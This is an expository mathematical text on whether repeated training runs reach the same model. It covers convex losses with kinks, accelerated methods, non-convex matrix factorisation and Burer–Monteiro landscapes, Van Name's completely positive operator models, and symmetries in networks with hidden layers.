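Some convex losses, such as the absolute error and the loss of the support vector machine, have kinks where the slope jumps. The table's entry for these losses, 1/(Tε²), does not contain δ, so a vanishingly small error can reduce agreement between runs as much as a larger one.

The loss |w| has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. With a step size of 0.1, runs at 0.0001 and −0.0001 move to −0.0999 and 0.0999. One step has taken them from 0.0002 apart to almost 0.2 apart. The next step brings them back together, but with many parameters the separations can add up. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

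max(0, x₁, …, x_T) + 2ε max(w + 1, 0),

where x₁, …, x_T and w are all parameters and start at zero. With exact gradients, the method treats the first part as flat and changes only w. Now suppose that a tiny rounding error makes x₁ slightly positive. The slope in that direction becomes 1, so the next step moves x₁ by the whole step size. If the error at that step makes x₂ slightly positive, x₂ moves next, and so on. After T steps, this run has moved by a full step in almost every x direction, while the exact run has moved in none.

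We can calculate how far apart the two runs end. The slope in w is 2ε, and w has to move by 1/2 to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. The step sizes must therefore add up to at least 1/(4ε), and T equal steps have size 1/(4Tε). A displacement of this size in about T directions gives a distance of

√T × 1/(4Tε) = 1/(4ε√T).

With ε = 0.01 and the standard 1/ε² = 10,000 steps, the runs end 0.25 apart, although their losses are almost equal. A smaller ε does not help, because the distance is 0.25 whenever the runs take 1/ε² steps. Bringing the runs within γ of each other takes 1/(16ε²γ²) steps. For γ = 0.01, that is 6.25 million steps, or 625 times the standard number.

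Ahn and colleagues use more elaborate losses to prove that the number of steps needed is also of order 1/(ε²γ²) for mini-batch noise and inexact starts. An inexact start also leaves a difference of order δ that more steps cannot remove. The proofs require a mild condition on the size of the first step.

For a convex loss with kinks and a fixed computing budget, the guarantees on agreement between runs are better for mini-batches than for the full-data updates that Van Name suggests. Suppose the loss is an average over m examples and the budget is T single-example gradients, all with rounding errors. Each full-batch step uses m of these gradients, so the guarantee for full-batch training is m/(Tε²) + δ²/ε². Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, attains 1/(Tε²) + δ²/ε² if it returns the average of its parameters over the run.

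### Does faster training cost agreement?

On smooth losses with exact gradients, gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent needs about 1/√ε, because it computes each gradient at a point extrapolated from its recent movement. For ε = 0.0001, that means 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. But acceleration can also magnify small differences between runs. *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2021) proves that on some convex losses, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially with the number of steps, although on quadratic losses it grows at most linearly. According to *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), exponential growth can occur even on smooth, strongly convex losses. In that case the growth must be temporary, because both runs eventually approach the single minimum, but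 training may stop before the gap has closed.

Ahn and colleagues conjectured that optimal reproducibility requires about 1/ε steps, which would rule out acceleration. Zhang and colleagues disproved this. Their method runs accelerated gradient descent on a penalised loss,

L(w) + (r/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the run's own starting point. If some minimum of L lies within a distance D of w₀, they set r = ε/D². The penalty then costs at most ε/2 in accuracy, which leaves ε/2 for the error in solving the penalised problem.

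Two runs with different starts, u and v, have different penalties and so different penalised minima, p and q. At these minima the gradients are zero:

∇L(p) + r(p − u) = 0 and ∇L(q) + r(q − v) = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and taking the inner product with p − q gives

(∇L(p) − ∇L(q))·(p − q) + r‖p − q‖² = r(u − v)·(p − q).

Convexity makes the first term non-negative, so ‖p − q‖ is at most ‖u − v‖, which means the two penalised minima are no further apart than the starts. Each run then solves its own problem accurately enough to finish within δ/2 of its minimum, so if the starts are at most δ apart, the outputs are at most 2δ apart. This bound holds even if the runs are unstable along the way. The number of steps is about 1/√ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

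"Optimal" here means that the gap between the runs grows by at most a constant factor. In the two-weight regression, for example, this penalty would not bring the runs from (0, 0) and (4, 0) together, because it pulls each run towards its own start. An ordinary ridge penalty can beat the δ² limit because it shrinks the starting point, which methods in the class of Ahn and colleagues cannot do.

With rounding errors, the accelerated method has a weaker guarantee than gradient descent. Its deviation is bounded by order δ²/ε^2.5 instead of δ²/ε², which for ε = 0.0001 allows a distance ten times as large. It also tolerates only smaller errors, with δ at most of order ε^1.25 instead of ε. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their approach cannot avoid these weaker guarantees. In their experiment on a quadratic problem with inexact gradients, adding the penalty greatly improved agreement between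 runs and slowed convergence only a little.

They find a similar pattern in smooth minimax problems, where training minimises a function over parameters in which it is convex and maximises it over parameters in which it is concave. Simple gradient descent ascent is reproducible but needs about 1/ε² steps. The extragradient method, which takes a trial step before each real one, needs only about 1/ε steps, but its reproducibility guarantee is much weaker when the starting point is inexact. Penalised versions match this faster rate up to logarithmic factors and keep the deviation between runs to the best possible order.

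These results don't reduce the computation needed to average out mini-batch noise. Stochastic gradient descent already attains the smallest possible deviation for a given T, so only increasing T can reduce it further. The new guarantees also don't cover losses with general kinks.

### Non-convex losses and fresh data

The lower limits also apply to non-convex losses, because broadening the class to include them keeps the convex losses used in the proofs. The guarantees do not extend to non-convex losses. Zhang and colleagues note that their penalty can still be used, but the minima of the penalised losses may be further apart than the starting points.

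This can fail badly for the loss (w² − 1)². With r = 0.01, a run that starts at 0.001 has its penalised minimum near 1, and a run that starts at −0.001 has it near −1, so a gap of 0.002 grows to about 2. A penalty with r = 5 makes the whole objective strongly convex, but it keeps the first run at about 0.005, where the original loss is almost 1, although its minimum is zero.

Arora and Zhang (2026), in *Replicable Machine Learning*, give a guarantee that covers non-convex losses, but it is for replicability, where two runs use fresh samples and share their internal randomness. For any loss with bounded slope on a bounded set of parameters, their procedure returns identical models in both runs with high probability. It chooses parameters at random, strongly favouring those with low training loss, and uses the shared randomness to coordinate the two runs' choices. With n examples, its expected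 loss exceeds the best possible by order 1/√n, which is optimal, but its running time is exponential.

Arora and Zhang's polynomial-time methods need convexity or, in an extension to neural networks, layers so wide that the network behaves almost like a linear model during training. For general convex losses, the excess shrinks only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the exponential-time procedure. They regard this as evidence of a fundamental trade-off, but they do not prove that no fast method can do better.

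### How far "robust" holds

Van Name's word "robust" fits best when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, as in ridge regression. Even then, a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee nearly equal weights. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the weights are within √(2ε/μ) of the minimiser, where μ is the strong convexity constant. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.14, so two runs could be up to 0.28 apart.

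Longer training narrows this gap at a rate that depends on the gradients. With exact gradients, each further decimal place of agreement takes a fixed number of extra steps. With mini-batch noise, the distance between runs shrinks as δ/(μ√T), so each further decimal place takes 100 times as many steps in total. Rounding limits how closely the runs agree, however long they train. If every gradient is accurate to within 10⁻⁷, two fully trained ridge models can still differ by up to 0.000002 when λ = 0.1, and by up to 0.0002 when λ = 0.001.

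Without strong convexity, the training loss can be robust to small computational errors, but the weights need not be. If the loss also has kinks, arbitrarily small errors can leave the weights of two runs a fixed distance apart unless training continues much longer than accuracy alone requires.

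## Non-convex objectives that still have one solution

A loss can have exactly one minimum without being convex. For example, w²/(1 + w²) is not convex because it flattens out when w is large. But it decreases towards w = 0 from both sides, so gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to w = 0 from any start. Strong convexity is therefore sufficient for pseudodeterminism but not necessary. Many useful exceptions come from problems whose parameters form a matrix, and Van Name's models are closely related to these.

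### The leading eigenvector

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If M records how the features of a dataset vary together, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the data vary most. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, find it by minimising

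f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. When M is the single number 1, this is a quarter of the loss (x² − 1)², which has two minima, so the problem is not convex.

Let the eigenvalues be λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_n ≥ 0, with unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_n. The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x, which is zero exactly when

Mx = ‖x‖²x.

So x is either zero or an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue, x = ±√λ_k u_k. The matrix of second derivatives is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M. At ±√λ_k u_k with k ≥ 2, the curvature along u₁ is λ_k − λ₁, which is negative, so these points are not minima. Neither is zero, where the curvature along u₁ is −λ₁. At ±√λ₁ u₁, the curvature is 2λ₁ along u₁ and λ₁ − λ_k along every other eigenvector, all positive. The only local minima are therefore √λ₁ u₁ and −√λ₁ u₁, and they have the same loss.

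Chi and colleagues plot an example in which M is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The minima are at about (0.87, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.87), where the loss is 0.06. The gradient is also zero at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 0.56, and at the origin, where the loss is 0.63.

The initialisation determines which sign a run returns. The sign doesn't matter if the model uses only xxᵀ, but if the model gives each data point z the score x·z, about half of all pairs of runs give opposite scores. A convention such as making the largest entry of x positive usually removes this difference.

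Uniqueness also depends on the gap between λ₁ and λ₂. If they are equal, there is a circle of minima (or a sphere, if more eigenvalues tie), and two runs will generally return different matrices xxᵀ. If they are nearly equal, the minimum is unique but training converges to it slowly. Chi and colleagues prove that once a run is close enough to a minimum, each step of a suitable constant size multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/(18λ₁). With λ₁ = 1, this guarantees that the distance halves every 25 steps if λ₂ = 0.5, but only every 1,250 steps if λ₂ = 0.99.

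### How gradient descent avoids saddle points

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, so a run could in principle end at a point that is not a minimum. In the eigenvector problem, every such point has negative curvature in at least one direction. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) call such points strict saddles and prove that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to one.

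One example is the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and replaces y with 1.1y − 0.1y³. A run that starts with y exactly zero converges to the saddle, but a random start has no chance of hitting that value. If y is small but not zero, it grows by about 10% per step until the run approaches a minimum. Starting from 0.001, y takes about 70 steps to pass 0.5, and starting from 0.000001, it takes about 140.

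For a general loss, the nearby starting points that converge to a strict saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume. Other starting points could still land on this surface after several steps. But if the step size is below 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss, each gradient step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the points that land on the surface after exactly t steps also have zero volume. The set of all points that ever land on the surface therefore has zero volume too.

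This argument applies to one saddle at a time, so it extends to countably many. Matrix problems often have continuous families of saddles, because rotating the parameters leaves the loss unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to such families, and to some losses whose curvature has no overall bound.

Escaping saddle points is not enough to make training pseudodeterministic. In the two-variable example, half of all randomly initialized runs end at (0, 1) and the other half at (0, −1). Runs agree only if all the local minima also represent the same model.

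### Filling in a matrix from some of its entries

Matrix completion is the task of reconstructing a matrix from some of its entries. Recommender systems use it to predict how people would rate films that they have not seen. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, study a symmetric d × d matrix M = ZZᵀ, where Z has only r columns and r is much smaller than d. Training looks for a matrix X of the same shape as Z that minimises

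½ Σ (M_ij − (XXᵀ)_ij)² + R(X).

The sum runs over the observed entries, and R(X) penalises unusually long rows of X. Ge and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every local minimum satisfies XXᵀ = M. The loss then has no spurious local minima, meaning ones that are not global, so gradient descent from a random start converges to a correct solution with probability one.

The proof assumes that each entry is observed at random with the same probability. It also assumes that no row of Z has a much larger norm than a typical row. Otherwise M could have only a few nonzero entries, and the sample would probably miss them all. If the rank is fixed and the matrices stay similarly well-behaved as d grows, the number of observed entries has to grow only slightly faster than d, although the matrix has d² entries.

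X itself is not unique, because multiplying it on the right by any rotation matrix Q leaves XXᵀ unchanged. Because of this parameter symmetry, runs can end with different X, but they all predict the same missing entries. With noisy observations, Ge and colleagues show that every local minimum still gives a matrix close to M.

The case r = 1 shows how the proof works. Let M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, and suppose first that every entry is visible. At a local minimum x, the gradient is zero, so (zzᵀ − xxᵀ)x = 0. Taking the inner product with x gives (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴. The curvature in the direction z cannot be negative, which gives

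‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1.

Since (x·z)² is at most ‖x‖², we have ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3, so x·z is not zero. Taking the inner product of the gradient with z gives (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0, so ‖x‖ = 1. Then (x·z)² = 1, so x is z or −z.

Unlike the eigenvector proof, this one uses only sums over the entries of the matrix. A large enough random sample estimates each sum accurately, so nearly the same argument works when most of the entries are missing. The estimates would be unreliable for vectors with a few very large entries, so the penalty R(X) discourages such vectors.

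The result can fail if the observed entries don't connect the parts of the matrix well. Suppose that z = (1, 0.1, 1) and that we see every entry of zzᵀ except the top right and bottom left corners, which both equal 1. The vector (1, 0, −1) is then a spurious local minimum. The gradient there is zero, the loss curves upward in every direction, and the loss is only 0.02, but the vector predicts −1 for the missing corners. The only evidence that the first and third entries of z have the same sign comes from their products with the small middle entry, and these are too small to move the run away from that minimum.

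*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) builds larger examples by the same mechanism. It starts from a problem with many equally good solutions and changes the data slightly so that only one remains optimal, up to changes of sign. The other solutions become spurious local minima. For an n × n matrix of rank r, there can be at least 2^(n−2r) − 1 essentially different spurious minima, which is 262,143 for n = 20 and r = 1.

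### How extra columns remove bad optima

The eigenvector and completion losses are non-convex in X but convex in the product XXᵀ (apart from the penalty on long rows). Matrices of the form XXᵀ are called positive semidefinite. Burer and Monteiro proposed solving large convex problems over positive semidefinite matrices by training the factor X instead of the full matrix. If the matrix is 10,000 × 10,000 and X has five columns, this reduces the number of parameters from 100 million to 50,000. However, the problem is not convex in X, so it may have spurious local minima.

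Adding columns to X can remove them. Journée, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Low-rank optimization for semidefinite convex problems*, prove that a local minimum is global whenever the columns of X are linearly dependent, which means that X has at least one column more than it needs. Without constraints, the proof is short. Let g be the convex loss as a function of the product, let P = XXᵀ, and let S be the gradient of g at P. At a local minimum SX = 0. If the columns are dependent, there is a unit vector c with Xc = 0. Adding εvcᵀ to X, for any vector v and small number ε, changes the product to

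(X + εvcᵀ)(X + εvcᵀ)ᵀ = P + ε²vvᵀ.

The loss therefore changes by about ε²vᵀSv, and since X is a local minimum, vᵀSv cannot be negative for any v. Now let Q be any other positive semidefinite matrix. Writing ⟨S, Q⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, convexity gives

g(Q) ≥ g(P) + ⟨S, Q⟩ − ⟨S, P⟩.

The last term is zero because SX = 0, and ⟨S, Q⟩ is not negative because Q is a sum of terms of the form vvᵀ. So no Q has a lower loss than P. If X has as many columns as rows, either its columns are dependent and the same argument applies, or X is invertible and SX = 0 implies S = 0. In both cases, every local minimum is global.

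Using as many columns as rows would give up the saving in memory. Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, shows that far fewer are enough if the loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex as a function of the product. If the best product has rank r*, then there are no spurious local minima when the number of columns r satisfies

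r > ¼(L/μ − 1)² r*.

For L/μ = 5 and r* = 2, nine columns are enough, even if the matrix has a million rows. Strong convexity also makes the best product unique, so every run that reaches a local minimum ends in the same model up to a rotation of X. Without extra columns, this guarantee holds only if L/μ is below 3.

Zhang tests this on a 5 × 5 problem with r* = 2 that has a spurious solution when X has three columns. About 95 of 100 runs that started close to the spurious solution got stuck there. With a fourth column, all 100 runs reached the global minimum. The 95% rate measures how strongly the spurious solution attracts nearby runs, so it is little guide to how often a run from an arbitrary start would fail.

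Zhang notes that extra columns also slow gradient descent from a geometric rate to a much slower one. The unneeded columns have to shrink to zero, and near zero the loss often depends on their fourth power, as w⁴/4 does. A model can therefore have a unique solution and still keep traces of its initialisation for a long time.

### When the bad optima are rare but real

Constraints complicate matters. A standard example comes from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. The Burer–Monteiro method gives each node a unit vector in p dimensions, where p is the number of columns of X, and minimises a weighted sum of the inner products between these vectors.

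Suppose there are four vectors a, a′, b and b′, and the cost is

‖a + a′‖² + ‖b + b′‖² + 4(a + a′)·(b + b′).

The lowest cost is −8, when a and a′ point the same way and b and b′ both point the opposite way. In the plane, however, training can get stuck with a pointing up, a′ down, b right and b′ left, where the cost is zero. Small movements make a + a′ nearly horizontal and b + b′ nearly vertical, so their inner product is almost zero, and the squares can only raise the cost. In three dimensions, this arrangement is no longer a minimum, because tilting a and a′ towards the viewer by ε and b and b′ away by ε lowers the cost to 4ε² + 4ε² − 16ε² = −8ε².

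This example belongs to a family that O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022) constructed in *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound* to show that spurious local minima can exist even when p(p + 1)/2 exceeds the number of constraints. Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2018), in *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs*, had proved that there are none above this bound for almost every choice of weights, but it was unclear whether any exceptions existed. Waldspurger and Waters (2018), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, slightly lowered the required p and showed that in Max-Cut it cannot go any lower. The table applies these results to a network with 1,000 nodes.

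| Dimensions p | Spurious local minima |
|---|---|
| 2 to 43 | Exist for a set of weights with positive volume, even if the best solution has rank one |
| 44 to 500 | Absent for almost all weights, but present for specially constructed ones |
| More than 500 | Absent for all weights |

In the four-vector example, the line through a and a′ can rotate relative to the line through b and b′ without changing the cost, so the bad minimum lies in a flat valley. Almost any small change to the weights tilts the valley, and training then slides along it until it reaches a way down. Someone testing random weights would therefore never see the failure.

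Waldspurger and Waters observe that, in practice, a few dimensions more than the rank of the best solution are usually enough. Newer work narrows the gap between theory and practice for particular problems. *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (2026), which studies how to recover orientations from noisy comparisons, notes that spurious minima become less likely as p grows. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) shows that, without noise, on the order of log⁵(2n) columns are enough to recover a signal of length n from measurements that lack phase information. Results like these concern the loss rather than a particular training method, so they apply to general algorithms, as *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) points out.

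### Van Name's operator model

Van Name's main example learns from pairs (x, y) of vectors with d complex entries. The model is a completely positive operator, a kind of map that describes how the state of a quantum system changes. It consists of n complex d × d matrices A₁, …, A_n, and it turns a matrix X into

E(X) = A₁XA₁* + … + A_nXA_n*,

where the star means transposing a matrix and taking complex conjugates. The smallest number of matrices that can express E is its Choi rank, so choosing n limits this rank. The model gives the pair (x, y) the score

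y*E(xx*)y = |y*A₁x|² + … + |y*A_nx|²,

which in quantum theory can represent the probability of finding state y after sending in state x. Training maximises the fitness

F(E) = average of log(y*E(xx*)y) − log‖E‖.

The average over the training pairs resembles a log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to its data. The last term subtracts the logarithm of a chosen norm, so making all the matrices larger does not improve the fitness. Different sets of matrices can give the same E, but this is a parameter symmetry.

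Van Name generated training pairs at random, ran gradient ascent from different starting points and kept finding the same local maximum. This is evidence of pseudodeterminism, but it doesn't prove that there is only one maximum. Even if 100 independent runs agree, other maxima could still attract about 3% of starts, since the chance that all 100 runs would miss them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a maximum that almost no run finds has little effect on whether repeated training gives the same model.

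Van Name found failures only with a single matrix (n = 1) and real numbers instead of complex ones. Even then, two runs were likely to agree. Van Name's explanation is that the models with finite fitness form several disconnected regions. A real number yᵀAx cannot change sign without passing through zero, where its logarithm is minus infinity.

We can see this in a small case where all the inputs are the same. The model then reduces to a single vector a of length 1, and its score for a target y is (y·a)². Let the targets be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best a is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, which scores 0.8 on both. The vector at right angles to it, (−0.45, 0.89), is also a local maximum, but it scores only 0.2 on both. Turning it in either direction lowers the fitness, which reaches minus infinity when a is perpendicular to one of the targets. Training from a random start ends at the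 worse maximum about 30% of the time, so two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

Complex numbers can go around zero. If we add iε(0.89, 0.45) to the worse vector and rescale it to length 1, both scores become (0.2 + 0.8ε²)/(1 + ε²). This rises steadily from 0.2 towards 0.8 as ε grows, so the worse vector is no longer a local maximum. Adding a second real matrix also provides a path, because the score becomes a sum of two squares, and one can stay positive while the other passes through zero. If ‖E‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the two maxima then merge into one, which combines the better and worse directions with weights 4 and 1 and scores 0.82 on both targets.

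### Do the optima merge as the rank grows?

Van Name expects this to happen in general, and suggests increasing n until the local maxima merge if there are several. The average log score is a concave function of E, so on a convex set of operators every local maximum is a global one. Van Name points out that concavity doesn't prove uniqueness for the actual model, since neither the operators of limited rank nor those of norm 1 form a convex set.

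For the Frobenius norm, we can remove the second obstacle. Scale a local maximum so that ‖E‖ = 1, and replace −log‖E‖ in the fitness with −½‖E‖². For every t > 0,

½t² ≥ ½ + log t,

with equality at t = 1. The new fitness is therefore at most F − ½ everywhere and equal to it at E, so E is still a local maximum. The new fitness is also strongly concave, which means that it has exactly one maximum over all completely positive operators.

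Only the limit on rank remains, and it has the Burer–Monteiro form. If we write the d² entries of each A_i as one column of a matrix Y, the fitness depends only on YY*. By the argument of Journée and colleagues, every local maximum then gives the same E when there are n = d² matrices, for any finite set of nonzero training vectors. For vectors with four entries, 16 matrices are enough. With fewer, any local maximum at which the matrices are linearly dependent still gives this E.

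This supports Van Name's expectation for large n but does not settle the question for smaller ranks. Zhang's much lower threshold does not apply directly, because it requires bounded curvature and the curvature of log s grows without limit as the score s approaches zero.

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Van Name had tried to construct training data on which the fitness has several maxima. The commenter worried that the fitness might have one maximum on most random examples but several on some important subset. Van Name had not looked into this much and considered it a low priority, partly because such data might not resemble real data. The worry is reasonable, because in Max-Cut between 44 and 500 dimensions, random weights would not reveal the bad cases that O'Carroll and colleagues constructed.

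Van Name's main reason for confidence was another experiment, in which two models started from different points and received the same sequence of training pairs, one pair per update. The distance between them shrank towards zero whatever the sequence was, even if neither model converged. The same happens with strongly convex losses when two runs share their mini-batches. In both cases, runs that see the data in different orders could still differ.

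### A unique optimum inherits the symmetries of the data

Van Name values a single optimum partly because it should make a model easier to interpret, and proves a theorem that gives one reason. Let T be a transformation that we can apply to both a dataset D and a model E, and suppose that applying it to both leaves the fitness unchanged:

F(TD, TE) = F(D, E).

If the dataset is symmetric under T, then TD = D, and so

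F(D, TE) = F(TD, TE) = F(D, E).

Therefore, if E is a global maximum, so is TE. If there is only one global maximum, then TE = E, so the model has the same symmetry as the data.

For the operator model, one such transformation swaps x and y in every pair and replaces each A_i with A_i*. This leaves the scores unchanged because |y*A_ix| = |x*A_i*y|. If every pair (x, y) occurs as often as (y, x), and the change doesn't affect the norm, the trained operator equals its own adjoint, the operator built from the matrices A_i*. Another transformation takes complex conjugates. If the training vectors are real and a complex model has a unique optimum, conjugation leaves the trained operator unchanged.

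The theorem needs only a unique global optimum, but without pseudodeterminism a training run may not end there. It can fail if the optimum isn't unique. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² stays the same when w changes sign, but its two minima, w = 1 and w = −1, swap places. The only point that stays fixed, w = 0, is a local maximum.

### A classifier that needs a regulariser

Van Name also describes a classifier with one matrix A_i for each of k classes. For an input u, the length ‖A_iu‖ measures how well class i fits. If v is the correct class, the main part of the fitness is

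G = average of (‖A_vu‖^r / (‖A₁u‖^r + … + ‖A_ku‖^r))^p,

where r is positive and p lies between 0 and 1. The fraction is the correct class's share of the total. To get probabilities from the trained model, we raise each share to the power 1 − p and rescale the results so that they sum to one. With p = ½, for example, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. This reverses the effect of training: if two thirds of the examples with a given input belong to class 1, G is highest when class 1 has a share of 0.8.

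Van Name reports that training on G alone is typically not pseudodeterministic, and adds the regulariser

R = λ(average of log‖A_vu‖ − (log‖A₁‖ + … + log‖A_k‖)/k).

The norms in the last part depend only on each matrix's singular values, and λ sets the strength of the regulariser. R favours matrices that respond strongly to examples of their own class, relative to the matrices' size. With R, different initialisations typically gave the same model up to symmetry and tiny rounding differences. As in ridge regression, the extra term makes the model easier to reproduce but also changes it.

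The regulariser does not guarantee a unique solution for every dataset. Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2, and each matrix has a single row. Then A₁ = (s, 0) and A₂ = (0, t) maximise both G and R for all nonzero s and t. The ratio of s to t depends on the initialisation, and it determines the probabilities for a new input such as (1, 1). In larger datasets with overlapping classes, the training examples can fix this ratio.

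### One optimum in each region

The disconnected regions that caused failures in the real operator model become part of the design in a multilinear classifier, which has several layers. Each layer has a list of real matrices, and the input selects some matrices from each list. The model adds up the selected matrices within each layer and multiplies the sums together. The shapes are such that the product is a single number W, whose sign is the predicted class. The fitness is

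average of log|W| − ½ Σ log‖Σ_j A_ij A_ijᵀ‖,

where A_ij is matrix j in layer i and the outer sum runs over the layers. The first term rewards large outputs, and the second makes the fitness independent of the overall scale of each layer.

This fitness depends only on the size of W, so it does not use the class labels. It is minus infinity wherever W = 0 for some training example, and these points divide the parameter space into regions. Within a region, the sign of every training output stays the same, so each region corresponds to one way of labelling the examples. Ten examples have up to 1,024 labellings, and the fitness can have a different maximum for each.

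Training therefore has two stages. The first maximises a different function, such as the sum of arctan(vW) over the examples, where v is 1 or −1 according to the class, until every sign is correct. The second maximises the fitness within the region where every sign is correct. In Van Name's experiments, each labelling typically had only one maximum, up to symmetry. If this holds, the final model depends on the labels but not on where in the region the second stage begins. The first stage is not guaranteed to find this region, which may not exist if the model is too small to fit all the labels.

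### What works and what does not

Van Name reports pseudodeterministic training for some multi-layer classifiers, word embeddings (which represent words as vectors or matrices), and models that measure the security of block ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard. Van Name has not achieved it for convolutional networks (common in image recognition), transformers (the usual architecture of language models), or generative adversarial networks (in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot tell from real examples). Training on mini-batches also makes pseudodeterminism harder to obtain.

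The rule that pseudodeterminism is robust for simple objectives and fragile for sophisticated ones comes from Van Name's reply to the question about adversarial data. Van Name's simple cases are linear models and convex optimisation, while in more complicated multi-layer models, Van Name says, the property is trivial to break and difficult to keep. This rule summarises experience with particular models and does not define sophistication. The number of parameters would be a poor measure of it, because in the Burer–Monteiro method each extra column adds parameters, and adding enough columns removes the bad optima.

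## How hidden layers create many solutions

The smallest network with a hidden layer has two weights. It multiplies its input x by a to get the activity of one hidden unit, then multiplies that by b, so it predicts abx. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, its loss is

½(ab − 1)².

A linear model with one weight w can represent the same functions as the two-layer model, but its loss ½(w − 1)² has only one minimum. The two-layer loss is zero at every point of the hyperbola ab = 1. It isn't convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both minima, while the loss at their midpoint (0, 0) is ½. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, also observe that a single hidden unit is enough to make the loss non-convex, even without a nonlinearity.

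### Traces of the starting point

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. It changes a at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2(ab − 1)ab + 2(ab − 1)ab = 0.

The difference a² − b² therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. A run from (2, 0) keeps a difference of 4 and ends where the curve a² − b² = 4 meets the hyperbola, at about (2.06, 0.49). A run from (0.5, 0.5) keeps a difference of 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run from (0.5, −0.5) also keeps a difference of 0, but a + b stays at 0 too, so the run converges to the saddle at (0, 0). A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the line a + b = 0. Runs end with both weights positive if a + b starts above 0, and with both negative if it starts below.

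All the minima give the same predictions, because replacing a by ca and b by b/c is a parameter symmetry. Training this model is therefore pseudodeterministic if two models count as the same when they compute the same function, but not if they must also have the same weights.

Larger networks keep more information about their starting points. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z) when its total input is z. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that in fully connected linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow conserves the squared length of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. A network with 1,000 hidden units thus keeps 1,000 numbers fixed from initialisation to the end of training. If there is no nonlinearity between two layers, gradient flow conserves a whole symmetric matrix, which for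 100 units contains 5,050 separate numbers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a similar law for tensor networks, which build a large array of numbers by multiplying smaller arrays. Du and colleagues emphasise one benefit of their law: layers with small initial weights end up similar in size.

Real training takes finite steps, so it conserves a² − b² only approximately. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that each step of size η multiplies this difference by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². With η = 0.1, the run from (2, 0) reduces it only from 4 to 3.94 and ends at about (2.04, 0.49). Larger steps have a stronger effect. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the curvature across the valley there, a² + b², is below 2/η. With η = 0.9, a minimum is stable only if both weights have sizes between 0.79 and 1.26. With η above 1, no minimum is stable.

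Weight decay removes the conserved difference altogether. Adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss gives

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²),

so the difference decays as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, a difference of 4 falls to 0.54 by time 10, or about 100 steps of size 0.1, and to 0.0002 by time 50. The hyperbola of minima shrinks to two points, a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). For λ = 0.1 these are (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), and both models predict 0.9 on the training example. A ridge penalty on a linear model always leaves one minimum, but here it leaves two mirror images. Raising λ to 1 or more does leave a single minimum, but it lies at (0, 0), where the model predicts zero for every input.

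Du and colleagues describe another penalty, which for this model is ⅛(a² − b²)². It leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the only minima and doesn't shrink the prediction. For the matrix version of the problem, it makes the solution unique up to rotation.

### Counting equivalent networks

With more than one hidden unit, a network has many more mirror images. Its n units can stand in n! orders. If each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit without changing the output:

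−b tanh(−ax) = b tanh(ax).

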